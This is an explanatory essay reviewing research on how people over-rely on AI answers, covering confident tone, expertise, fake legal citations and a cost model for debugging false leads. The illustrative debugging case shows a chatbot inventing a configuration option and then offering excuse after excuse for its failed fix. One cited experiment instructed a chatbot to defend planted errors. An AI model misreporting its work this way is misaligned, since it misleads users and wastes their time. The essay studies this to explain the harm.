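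In Study 1a, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers used recorded wrong answers instead. In that study, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The later studies added a financial incentive for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Studies 2 and 3, people chose whether to see the advice. In Study 4, it appeared automatically next to every question, much as AI summaries appear above search results. Each cell below shows the figure without AI advice, then with it.

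| Study | Money at stake | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In the condition of Study 2 without money, wrong answers rose with the advice from about 55% of all questions to 89%, while right answers fell by almost two thirds. Besides filling in blanks, the advice must have led some people to give up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

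They were also much more confident. In Study 2, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People rated their confidence even when they had declined to answer, which presumably lowered the average without AI. But even if all of those ratings had been zero, the average for the questions people did answer would have been only about 36.

Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. In Study 2, they asked for advice on fewer of the six questions when money was at stake (4.93, versus 5.44 when it wasn't) and answered more questions correctly. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payment accompanied every question, they also declined more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people without AI more willing to decline and that AI would weaken this effect, but none of the three studies confirmed this. Money had a small effect and AI a large one,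 and the two effects were largely independent.

The payment rule is the error penalty that Kalai and colleagues used for models, with L = 1, so answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. With money at stake in Study 2, people who had AI advice were on average 73.5% confident, so by their own estimate they were right to answer, but they lost about 38 cents each over the six questions. People without AI lost about 8 cents, and declining every question would have cost nothing. The incentive worked poorly because people misjudged how likely their answers were to be correct.

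### Following right and wrong advice

The advice in the film studies was nearly always wrong, so those studies can't show whether people distinguish good advice from bad. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) varied the quality of the advice. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. A classic question from the test asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think of 10 cents first, but the answer is 5 cents.

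Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short, confident justification.

In Study 1, people without the assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give faulty ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct advice and 79.8% of the faulty advice. They were also more confident in their performance overall (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly when they received more faulty answers.

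Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Across the three experiments, people who consulted a faulty assistant gave its wrong answer in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. People rejected the assistant's answer and answered correctly in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but were still wrong in 7.1%.

The 73.2% probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The faulty assistant gave the wrong answers that the questions are designed to tempt people into, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Some people would have given the same wrong answer without the assistant. Others may have thought hard, made the usual mistake and found that the assistant's answer matched theirs. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a safer measure of the harm the assistant did.

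The other two studies changed the conditions. Study 2 gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Study 3 paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each question whether they were right. The table shows how often people followed the assistant after consulting it.

| Study and condition | Followed correct advice | Followed faulty advice |
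|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

People who received neither payment nor feedback followed faulty advice almost as often as correct advice, while those who received both followed correct advice 34 percentage points more often than faulty advice. Similarly, in the experiment where people guessed strangers' weights, free feedback largely removed a confident adviser's advantage. The study doesn't show whether the payment or the feedback caused the change, because participants got both or neither.

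Even with payment and feedback, people followed more than half of the faulty advice. Participants who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow this advice in every condition, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### When following the AI makes sense

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender "is not inherently irrational". If an adviser is usually right, following it without much thought saves time and improves the result.

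In their Study 1, correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and faulty advice lowered it by 14. The assistant was right about half the time, so people with access to it answered about 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for people without it. If people responded to advice the same way at other levels of reliability, access to the assistant would have improved overall accuracy as long as its advice was correct more than about 36% of the time.

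A similar argument applies to the film questions. People working alone got about 28% of them right, so anyone who expected the AI to do better had good reason to follow it. Participants never saw the model's name, and those who had used other chatbots in 2026 would probably have expected it to score much higher than 28%. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

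People can defer to other humans in this way too. In the weight-guessing experiment, people who got no feedback followed a confident human adviser almost completely. Marcoccia and colleagues, however, contrast deference to AI with earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. The film and reasoning studies didn't present the same wrong answers under a person's name, so they can't show that people defer to AI more than to a confident stranger.

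The stronger evidence of misplaced trust is that people follow the AI almost as often when it is wrong as when it is right. A reader who follows 93% of correct advice and 80% of faulty advice is hardly filtering it. This may do little harm if the model is right 95% of the time, but the reader will still accept most of its wrong answers, such as an invented drug dose.

### How much the tone itself matters

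A wrong answer from an AI differs from no answer in several ways. It is specific, quick and usually fluent, and it comes from a system with a good reputation. In the film and reasoning experiments, the wrong answers had all of these features as well as a confident tone, so the results don't show that confidence persuaded anyone. To test the effect of tone, researchers have to give different people the same answer, worded with different levels of confidence.

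The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues comes close. Some readers saw an answer with "I am sure" and others saw the same answer with "I am not sure". For all three models, readers were more confident in the answer when the wording was confident. But the longer explanations also differed in content. For a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the unsure version wrongly suggested that the carts might then move in different directions. Readers may have reacted to that argument as well as to the hedge. When the answer came without an explanation, only the statement of confidence changed.

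*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses a stricter design. It makes an explanation's tone hedged, neutral or confident by swapping in words such as "might", "likely" or "definitely". It assigns the tone at random, whether or not the reasoning contains an error, and checks that the edits don't change features such as length. Any effect of tone on readers therefore can't be due to better reasoning.

Studies that display a model's confidence separately from its answer find effects of very different sizes. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed people chatbot answers about gardening, maths and medicine, with the confidence given as a percentage, a label, a coloured bubble or a phrase. Whether the confidence was high or low had a reliable but very small effect on how accurate people thought the answers were, accounting for about 0.7% of the variation that the other factors didn't explain.

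In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the corresponding figure was 12%, though the study measured people's confidence in their own decisions after getting AI advice. On a scale from 1 to 7, their confidence averaged about 5.9 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. Whether the advice was correct mattered less (5.8 compared with 5.7). The AI may have been more certain about easier cases, which could explain part of the effect of its certainty.

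What counts as a confident tone also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 96% of GPT-4o's English answers contained moderate or strong expressions of certainty, while 59% of the phrases expressing a degree of certainty in its Japanese answers were hedges. This matches how speakers of the two languages usually write. A hedge used only for politeness is little evidence of whether an answer is right, so a Japanese reader who took every hedge as a warning would doubt too many answers. The paper reports overreliance across languages, though the pattern varied.

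A warm tone can also mislead people. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. Warmth made no significant difference to how often they agreed with correct answers.

These experiments show that people respond to explicit statements of doubt, so they do apply the confidence heuristic to chatbots. The experiments provide less evidence about ordinary answers, which simply state a fact. In those cases, the length of the explanation and the mere availability of an answer may matter as much as the tone.

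### Scrutiny in real conversations

Participants in an experiment may be careless because nothing they care about depends on the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studies people's own conversations instead. It uses 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, taken from two public collections of English-language chats, mostly with ChatGPT but also with Gemini, Grok and Perplexity.

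In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a verifiable claim or recommendation. A language model labeled each of these replies as checking (asking for a source or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"), challenging (disputing the answer or proposing a correction), or accepting (everything else). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and accepted the other 71.3%.

The wording of an answer poorly predicted what the user would do. Hedging slightly increased the probability that users would check an answer relative to accepting it, by about 10%. A model that used only features of the answer, such as hedges, links and disclaimers, predicted users' reactions with a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based on the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.59, which is better but still weak.

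Many answers sounded better sourced than they were. About 32% were flagged as appealing to research, experts or some other authority, though correcting for the detector's errors lowers that figure to about 21%. Only 1.3% contained a web address. Users checked and challenged answers with these appeals more often than answers without them.

Users' scrutiny also varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing tasks (5.2%), perhaps because technical errors are easier to notice.

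Biswas and Lin didn't measure whether the answers were right, so the 71.3% isn't a rate of overreliance. Users may also have looked things up elsewhere without mentioning it. But the data leave out everyone who read an answer and left without replying, and some of them may have acted on a hallucination.

Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" is also a weak check, since the reply comes from the same system that made the claim. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with tasks close to everyday use. Seventy-seven people, mostly young adults, used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, such as false admission prices, and told it to defend them if a user objected.

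They recorded every click, scroll and paste, and measured overreliance by how much the planted errors affected the finished work. On the trip-planning task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who relied on it less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text. They also tended to read the task closely before turning to the chatbot.

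One group of nine users paused for a long time before typing a question to the chatbot, then deleted and rewrote parts of it. They seemed to have doubts, but they still accepted the false information. Doubt doesn't protect users who can only resolve it by asking the same chatbot again.

These patterns are correlations, and the researchers picked them out of many clusters in the recordings. The conditions also encouraged copying, since participants were told to use the chatbot and needed it to finish each task within the 15-minute limit. But *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found similar copying among people who wrote plans and could ask an AI for advice. When they asked, 53% of the plans they submitted were more than 80% similar to the AI's text.

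### Rejecting correct answers

People also make the opposite mistake, underreliance, when they reject correct AI answers. In Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiments, people who had consulted the assistant overrode its correct advice 7% of the time in Study 1 and about 20% of the time in Study 2 when they had no time limit. With a 30-second limit, they didn't follow it in about a third of cases, though some may have run out of time.

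In Study 1, people got more questions wrong by not consulting the assistant than by rejecting its advice. On questions where the assistant was set to give correct answers, they got 29% wrong. They hadn't consulted it on 46% of these questions, and people working alone get about 54% wrong, so not consulting it accounts for roughly 25 of the 29 percentage points. Rejected advice accounts for the other 4. But people couldn't know when the assistant would be right, and it was wrong half the time.

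Rejecting advice is a mistake only if the person's own answer is worse. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who changed the models' exam answers made them slightly less accurate. The original answers were right 39% of the time and the replacements 33% of the time, so the participants' doubts weren't a reliable guide to the models' errors.

People may rely on a chatbot too little after they catch it in an error. In *When Should I Trust This?*, participants' trust rose by 0.45 points when they learned that an answer was correct and fell by 1.42 points when they learned that it was wrong. If such changes simply added up, a chatbot would have to be right about 76% of the time to keep a user's trust steady. This applies only to errors that users discover, so a chatbot whose errors are hard to spot could keep more trust than a more accurate one whose errors are obvious.

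People's reliance on AI also varies with what they believe about themselves and the AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* found that people who were more confident in their own planning used less of the AI's text, while those who were more confident in the AI used more. *The Decision to Verify* found that people agreed less with a chatbot when they thought a question was too difficult for it, whether or not its answer was correct. This belief predicted their agreement better than the answer's correctness did.

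## How far technical knowledge protects a reader

Most experiments on AI advice have tested members of the public. Experts may be harder to fool, but this depends on whether they know the subject, how language models work, or the particular fact that the model has stated.

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, the researcher Sam Illingworth (2026) recounts asking Claude to summarise a paper in April 2026. The summary included a finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change and didn't look at memory.

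A memory researcher could have judged whether the 27% was plausible, but might well have accepted it because verse is a familiar memory aid. People who build language models would have known that the models sometimes invent figures, but this would not have helped them tell an invented figure from a real one. Illingworth spotted the error because he had co-written the paper. He says he could not otherwise have known from the summary alone.

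Subject knowledge lets a reader catch claims that contradict what they already know, such as a drug dose a hundred times too high. But pretraining teaches models to produce plausible text, so many fabricated claims are consistent with an expert's general knowledge of the subject.

A reader who understands AI knows how often to expect errors. On the AA-Omniscience test, when Claude Fable 5.2 gives an answer instead of declining, it is wrong about 13% of the time. A reader who knows this can be 87% confident in each answer to questions of that difficulty and be perfectly calibrated, but will be equally confident in the right and wrong answers.

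A reader who knows the fact can compare it with the answer. Even this fails if the reader trusts the model more than their own memory, as some people apparently did in the experiments with film questions.

### Why experts ask about what they don't know

People rarely ask a question when they already know the answer. Suppose a pharmacist knows the standard doses of 900 out of 1,000 drugs. If researchers tested her on all 1,000, she could spot a wrong dose from memory 90% of the time. At work, though, she mostly asks the model about the other 100. If those drugs make up 90% of her questions, and the model is equally likely to be wrong about any drug, she will catch only 10% of the wrong doses from memory.

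The model is probably also more likely to be wrong about the drugs she doesn't know. Both learned from what people have written, so a drug that rarely appears in print is likely to be unfamiliar to her and a source of errors for the model. Experiments in which researchers choose the questions may therefore overstate how much expertise protects people in their own work.

This argument doesn't cover every use of a chatbot, because people also give models work that they could do themselves. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about using ChatGPT. One respondent used it to shorten or rearrange texts they had written, and discarded any result they didn't like. Someone who works this way knows what the text should say and has a good chance of noticing an invented addition.

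### Programmers who missed errors in ChatGPT's answers

Programming is a good test of whether subject knowledge protects readers, because programmers can often run an answer to see if it works. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5. They checked its answers against the accepted human answers and documentation, and found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained at least one error.

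ChatGPT made errors on 45% of the most-viewed questions and 58% of the least-viewed ones. If programmers also know more about popular topics, ChatGPT was least reliable where they most need help.

The researchers then asked 12 people with programming experience, nearly all students, to judge answers to eight of the questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one in the same format, without being told which was which. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average. They could search the web and run code, but they couldn't look the question up on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

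Participants failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions (63%) wrongly, so participants evidently didn't favour its correct answers. They correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, so not knowing the source doesn't explain most of the misses.

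Polished writing may explain some of the missed errors. When the researchers asked participants why they had missed them, 7 of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and its comprehensive, readable solutions. A separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers found that ChatGPT's answers contained 13% more words associated with confidence and influence than the human answers, and 10% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps". They didn't contain significantly more words of certainty, such as "always". This matches other early chatbots, which sounded confident mainly because they left out hedges.

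However, the researchers didn't vary the style while keeping the content the same, and people don't always know what misled them. A wrong answer with a detailed explanation also takes longer to check, so participants may have run out of time.

Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between participants' familiarity with a topic and whether they overlooked errors in answers about it, although six participants blamed their own lack of expertise. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that self-rated knowledge of a topic didn't help people judge GPT-3.5's exam answers.

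These results don't show that expertise is useless. Kabir's participants rated only 56 pairs of answers in total, so the test could have detected only a large effect. They also rated their own familiarity with the topics and could skip those they didn't know. Above all, every participant knew how to program. People who can't program would presumably have caught far fewer than 61% of the wrong answers.

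The 52% error rate is out of date because it describes a model from early 2023. The 39% miss rate depends on the readers as well as the model, so it may be less outdated, but it may not still hold. Newer models make different mistakes, and people who see fewer errors may look for them less carefully.

### Knowing how AI works

People who know that chatbots hallucinate don't necessarily trust them less. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 82% of the 187 people who used language models knew about hallucinations, and 68% said they had come across one. But 49% said their experience with hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a significant one.

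Readers can lose trust in AI without getting better at detecting its errors. After seeing an example in the survey, one participant who apparently hadn't known about hallucinations wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now made them feel insecure. This person had good reason to be more careful, but couldn't use the example to work out which of those answers were wrong.

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who know more about AI are better at judging their own work with it. In two studies, participants answered 20 logic questions from the US law school entrance test and then estimated how many they had got right. Those using AI had to consult GPT-4o at least once per question. The second study added a group without AI and a bonus for accurate estimates.

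| Group | Correct out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with GPT-4o (246 people) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with GPT-4o (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

People who used GPT-4o got more questions right but still greatly overestimated how well they had done. On average, they did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone, which scored 13.65. They could also barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In Study 1, they were 82% confident in their right answers and 77% confident in their wrong ones.

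The AI users also filled in an AI literacy questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. People who reported more technical understanding didn't score higher on the logic questions, but they overestimated their scores by more (the correlation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second). In the second study, they were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

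Greater technical understanding went with only slightly more overestimation, so Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, put it too strongly in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* by saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". A correlation of 0.2 means that technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. In Study 1, someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would have overestimated their score by only about 0.8 of a question more than the average participant.

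The questionnaire also measured what people believed about their knowledge. Someone who rates their understanding of AI generously may also rate their logic score generously, without either causing the other. The group without AI didn't fill in the questionnaire, so the researchers couldn't check whether such people also overestimate their scores when working without AI.

The results also don't show that AI makes people overestimate themselves. In Study 2, the group without AI overestimated their scores by about as much as the AI users did. The first study had seemed to suggest an effect of AI because its participants were more overconfident than people in an earlier study without AI.

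Skill at a task normally helps people judge their own performance. Weaker performers tend to overestimate themselves more than strong ones, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Using a statistical model, Fernandes and colleagues found this pattern among people working alone but not among AI users. In the raw scores from Study 1, the weakest group of AI users still overestimated themselves by 4.5 questions, compared with 1.7 for the strongest. In the researchers' model, this difference comes from a general optimism that affected everyone.

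One likely reason is that participants were often reporting GPT-4o's performance rather than their own. 59% described relying on it heavily, such as by copying in the question without assessing the reply. Aalto University reports that most users rarely prompted it more than once per question. Someone who copies an answer gets little sense of how hard the question was, even if they know a lot about AI.

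The study therefore gives no reason to think that technical knowledge of AI makes people noticeably more gullible, but it suggests that such knowledge, at least as they assess it themselves, doesn't protect them much. Experienced software developers have also misjudged how AI affects their own speed.

Knowledge of AI should be more useful when it is specific. A reader who has learned that models often invent references, or that a model can recognise a person's name without having learned details about the person, knows which parts of an answer to check, but still has to check them. A questionnaire about general technical understanding doesn't measure this specific knowledge.

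### Invented citations in court filings

Some lawyers have filed documents that cite decisions invented by a chatbot, even though they know their subject, have access to legal databases and risk their reputations by misleading a court. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material, typically fake citations.

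The database has grown tenfold in about a year. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) reported 149 cases in June 2025, including 39 new ones from May. By 4 June 2026 the total was 1,545, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a short note on the website TinyApps.

The total of 1,545 cases is not a count of professional errors, because it includes people representing themselves. The database records whether the person who used AI was one of them, a lawyer or an expert. eDiscovery Today points to an early example, *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, decided on 14 June 2023, eight days before the ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, which many people think of as the first case of this kind. The plaintiff in *Scott*, who had no lawyer, had submitted several fake citations and quotations, and the court surmised that AI had generated them.

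The database also doesn't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. 1,545 filings with fabrications would be about 1.5% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but about 0.015% of 10 million. Charlotin notes that the database doesn't track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings.

The number of bad filings is uncertain too. Charlotin's database misses fabrications that nobody noticed, since they can't lead to a ruling, but it includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The growth is just as hard to interpret. People may be using AI more, judges and opposing lawyers may be checking citations more often, or Charlotin may be finding more of the rulings.

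The database shows that legal training doesn't reliably prevent this kind of error. A fake citation can have believable parties, a real court and a correctly formatted reference, and the legal point it supports may even be right. No lawyer remembers every published decision, so a lawyer reading the citation usually can't tell from memory whether the case exists.

However, they can look it up, and they learn how to do that in legal training. Most of these filings probably come from failing to check rather than from misunderstanding the law. *The Decision to Verify* found a similar split among people using a chatbot to search for information. All participants had access to fact-checking tools, but some always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did, depending on characteristics of the user.

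Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and over half reported making mistakes at work because they had relied on it too much. Court filings may differ from other work because an opponent has a reason to look up every citation.

### When expertise helps

Expertise also appears to help people notice hallucinations. Ryser and colleagues conclude from their survey that knowledge of the subject is one factor in how far people trust a chatbot. Of the participants who had come across a hallucination, 58% said they recognised it mainly by the poor quality of the content, describing answers that were inconsistent or wrong. Another 5% relied on intuition (quick judgments based on experience) or common sense.

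These accounts cover errors that people caught, so they can't show how many those people missed. Someone who believed every hallucination would have reported none, as would someone who had never encountered one. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Obvious errors are also overrepresented in such accounts, which makes hallucinations seem easier to spot than they are. The participants volunteered through a university, LinkedIn and email, and may have been more interested in AI than most users.

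Subject knowledge should help readers catch some errors. An engineer can reject a load capacity that is too high for the type of elevator, and a doctor can reject a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms, even if neither knows the right answer. The more rules a subject has, the more likely an invented answer is to break one. Birthdays, paper titles and court case names follow few rules, so an expert has little to test them against.

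Expertise also helps when a question contains everything needed to answer it, but only if the reader uses that expertise to check the answer. A reader who can do the algebra can find the mistake in a wrong answer to a maths problem without looking anything up. This may be why people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow faulty advice in Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiments. But the logic questions that Fernandes and colleagues used were also self-contained, and most participants relied on GPT-4o anyway.

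Experts often know how to test an answer when they can't judge it by reading. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, all 12 participants ran at least some of the code, and seven looked up terms or concepts they didn't know. They tended to miss errors when testing took more work, such as setting up a program or reading long documentation. Ten read the answers for flaws in logic, which takes less effort but favours well-written answers.

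Knowing the limits of one's own knowledge can also help. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said they would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions in areas they knew nothing about, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. About 11% of participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation in a similar way.

This is a sensible way to decide when to check, but it can lead people to confuse how likely an answer is to be right with how much an error would matter. Another participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported 70–80% trust when the answer had to be correct. The answer is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, and only the consequences of an error change. Experts may misjudge those consequences if a question in their own field seems too routine to check.

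## How false leads cost time in debugging

In the study by Kabir and colleagues, programmers failed to notice 39% of the time that a wrong ChatGPT answer was wrong. A programmer who misses such an error at work will probably act on the answer. If the answer is a diagnosis, it also determines where they look next.

Debugging is a search for the fault, or defect, that causes a failure such as a crash or a wrong total. Several faults could usually explain the same failure, so a developer starts with the most likely one or the quickest to check and moves on when a test rules it out.

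Suppose a page loads slowly and the developer can think of four possible causes, each of which takes 20 minutes to check. If a chatbot wrongly suggests a fifth, checking it adds 20 minutes. The developer loses little else if they then go back to the list. They lose much more time if they treat the diagnosis as settled and look for reasons why the fix didn't work, because they are then only checking variations on the wrong cause.

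In debugging, a false lead is a wrong explanation that a developer spends time pursuing. Developers also get false leads from colleagues and old forum posts, but those sources rarely supply a new explanation within seconds each time the last one fails, whereas a chatbot can do so indefinitely.

### An invented configuration option

In an illustrative case, staff at a company export sales reports from a web application. One Monday, large exports start failing after about a minute with the message "connection closed". Maya, a developer, describes this to a chatbot, which replies that the database client closes idle connections after 60 seconds and that adding `keep_idle_open: true` to the configuration file will fix the problem.

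The client has no such option. But the name resembles those of real options, and the diagnosis explains why the exports fail after a minute. The client also ignores settings it doesn't recognise, so Maya gets no error message.

The next export fails. The chatbot says that the setting takes effect only after a full restart. When the restart doesn't help, it moves the option to another part of the file. Then it attributes the failure to an old version of the client and recommends an upgrade. The upgrade breaks two unrelated features, which take 40 minutes to fix. One export then succeeds, and Maya thinks she is making progress, but it succeeded only because the report was small enough to finish within a minute.

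After 90 minutes, Maya runs a large export directly on the server, and it works. Exports requested from a browser also pass through a proxy, a program that relays requests to the application. On Friday, a colleague set the proxy to close any request that lasts longer than 60 seconds. Maya changes one line, and the exports work again.

A failed fix is normally strong evidence against the diagnosis behind it. Suppose Maya was 80% sure of the diagnosis at first. If it was right, the fix had perhaps a 10% chance of failing anyway, for example because of a typing mistake. If it was wrong, the fix was certain to fail. By Bayes' rule, the first failure should have lowered her confidence to

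0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 29%.

The remark about restarting changed this calculation. If a correct fix would also fail 90% of the time without a restart, Maya's confidence falls only to 78%. Each new excuse had the same effect, so she could watch the fix fail three times and still believe it was correct. Such excuses are hard to dismiss because they are sometimes true. Many programs do need a restart before a new setting takes effect.

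### A model of the cost

Suppose a fault takes 60 minutes to fix without help. A correct diagnosis cuts this to 15 minutes. A wrong one adds v minutes before the developer drops it, after which the fault still takes 60 minutes. If the diagnosis is right with probability p, the average time is

15p + (60 + v)(1 − p).

This equals 60 minutes, so that the help breaks even, when

p = v/(v + 45),

where 45 is the number of minutes a correct diagnosis saves.

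| Minutes lost to a wrong diagnosis (v) | Help breaks even when the diagnosis is right | Average time if it is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 67% of the time | 55.5 minutes |
| 30 | 40% of the time | 37.5 minutes |
| 5 | 10% of the time | 30 minutes |

Maya lost 90 minutes. A developer who always pursues a wrong diagnosis for that long saves less than 5 minutes per fault on average by using a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, and spends two and a half hours on each of the three faults in ten that it gets wrong. Dropping wrong diagnoses after 30 minutes would save another 18 minutes per fault. The chatbot's accuracy would have to rise from 70% to about 83% to save the same amount of time. A quick, early test of the diagnosis can therefore save as much time as a more accurate chatbot, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a new model to use one.

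Tests also take time when the diagnosis is right. If a five-minute test comes on top of every diagnosis and catches all the wrong ones, the break-even point is 11% instead of 10%. More generally, a test that takes c minutes is worth doing if

v(1 − p) > c.

If catching a false lead saves 90 minutes (v = 90), a five-minute test saves time on average unless the chatbot is right more than about 94% of the time. For a one-minute test, such as searching the documentation for `keep_idle_open`, the threshold is about 99%.

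The model probably overestimates how much time chatbots save, because they are likely to be right most often about common faults, which developers would have found quickly anyway. If a correct diagnosis saves only 10 minutes and a wrong one adds 30, the chatbot has to be right 75% of the time to break even. However, a wrong diagnosis can still help, because ruling it out narrows the search.

Confident wording probably increases v. In the weight-guessing experiment by Sah and colleagues, people were less likely to pay for feedback when their adviser was confident. Similarly, a developer who feels sure of a diagnosis has less reason to test it early.

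### The main forms of false lead

Some false leads are easy to detect, such as the package names that language models sometimes invent. Programs often rely on packages, bundles of ready-made code that developers download by name from a public registry. In a study by Spracklen and colleagues, which *PackMonitor* (2026) summarises, 16 models produced over a million package recommendations in response to around 40,000 programming questions. Invented names were common enough to start a line of research, and *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that how often models invent them depends on the model, its size and the programming language.

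*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages recommended by eight models didn't exist. The share fell to 11.5% when the models received relevant documents to draw on. These figures are a poor guide to the best current models, because the eight include very small ones. One with about 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named. The overall rate also depends on the counting method, and would have been 32.3% rather than 24.7% without a correction for modules that come with Python itself.

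An invented package usually wastes only a few minutes of a developer's time, because the installation fails. An invented function tends to stop the program with an error that names it, so it is also quick to find. But the installation can succeed if somebody has since registered the invented package name. *PackMonitor* explains that attackers can collect the names that models often invent and publish malicious packages under them. A developer who installs one then has a security problem and sees no installation error.

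Unsupported root causes are harder to catch, because the model names a cause that exists and fits the symptoms, but nothing in the evidence favours it over other causes. How often this happens depends heavily on the system. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 single-line faults in short Python programs and had three AI agents find them. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools, for example to run a program. Even without tools, the agents found the faulty line in 98.2% to 99.9% of cases.

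The researchers then rewrote the programs without changing their behavior. When other researchers had tried this on earlier systems, the systems missed 78% of the faults they could previously find. The new agents still found 96.7% to 99.9%. Their accuracy fell most when the rewriting restructured loops and conditions. In most of the new errors there, the agents blamed conditions containing a double negative, which looked odd but worked correctly.

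This setting was close to ideal for diagnosis. The original programs typically had 8 to 19 lines, depending on difficulty. The agents had a precise description of what each program should do and knew that it contained exactly one fault.

Diagnosis is much harder in a large system that is already running. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests agents on incidents in Kubernetes, software that runs a company's programs across many machines. An agent gets alerts, logs and a map of the system, and has to name the components responsible for the failure. When the test came out in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led the frontier models with 47%, according to the website tokenfeed. Newer models have since replaced these and may score higher. Jha et al. reported in *ITBench* that agents resolved only 11.4% of the comparable scenarios in IBM's original test, but the two tests differ too much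 to show a trend.

If a score of 47% meant that 47% of diagnoses were right, which is a simplification, the limit for v in the cost model would be about 40 minutes. Above that, following the agent's diagnoses would take longer on average than working without them.

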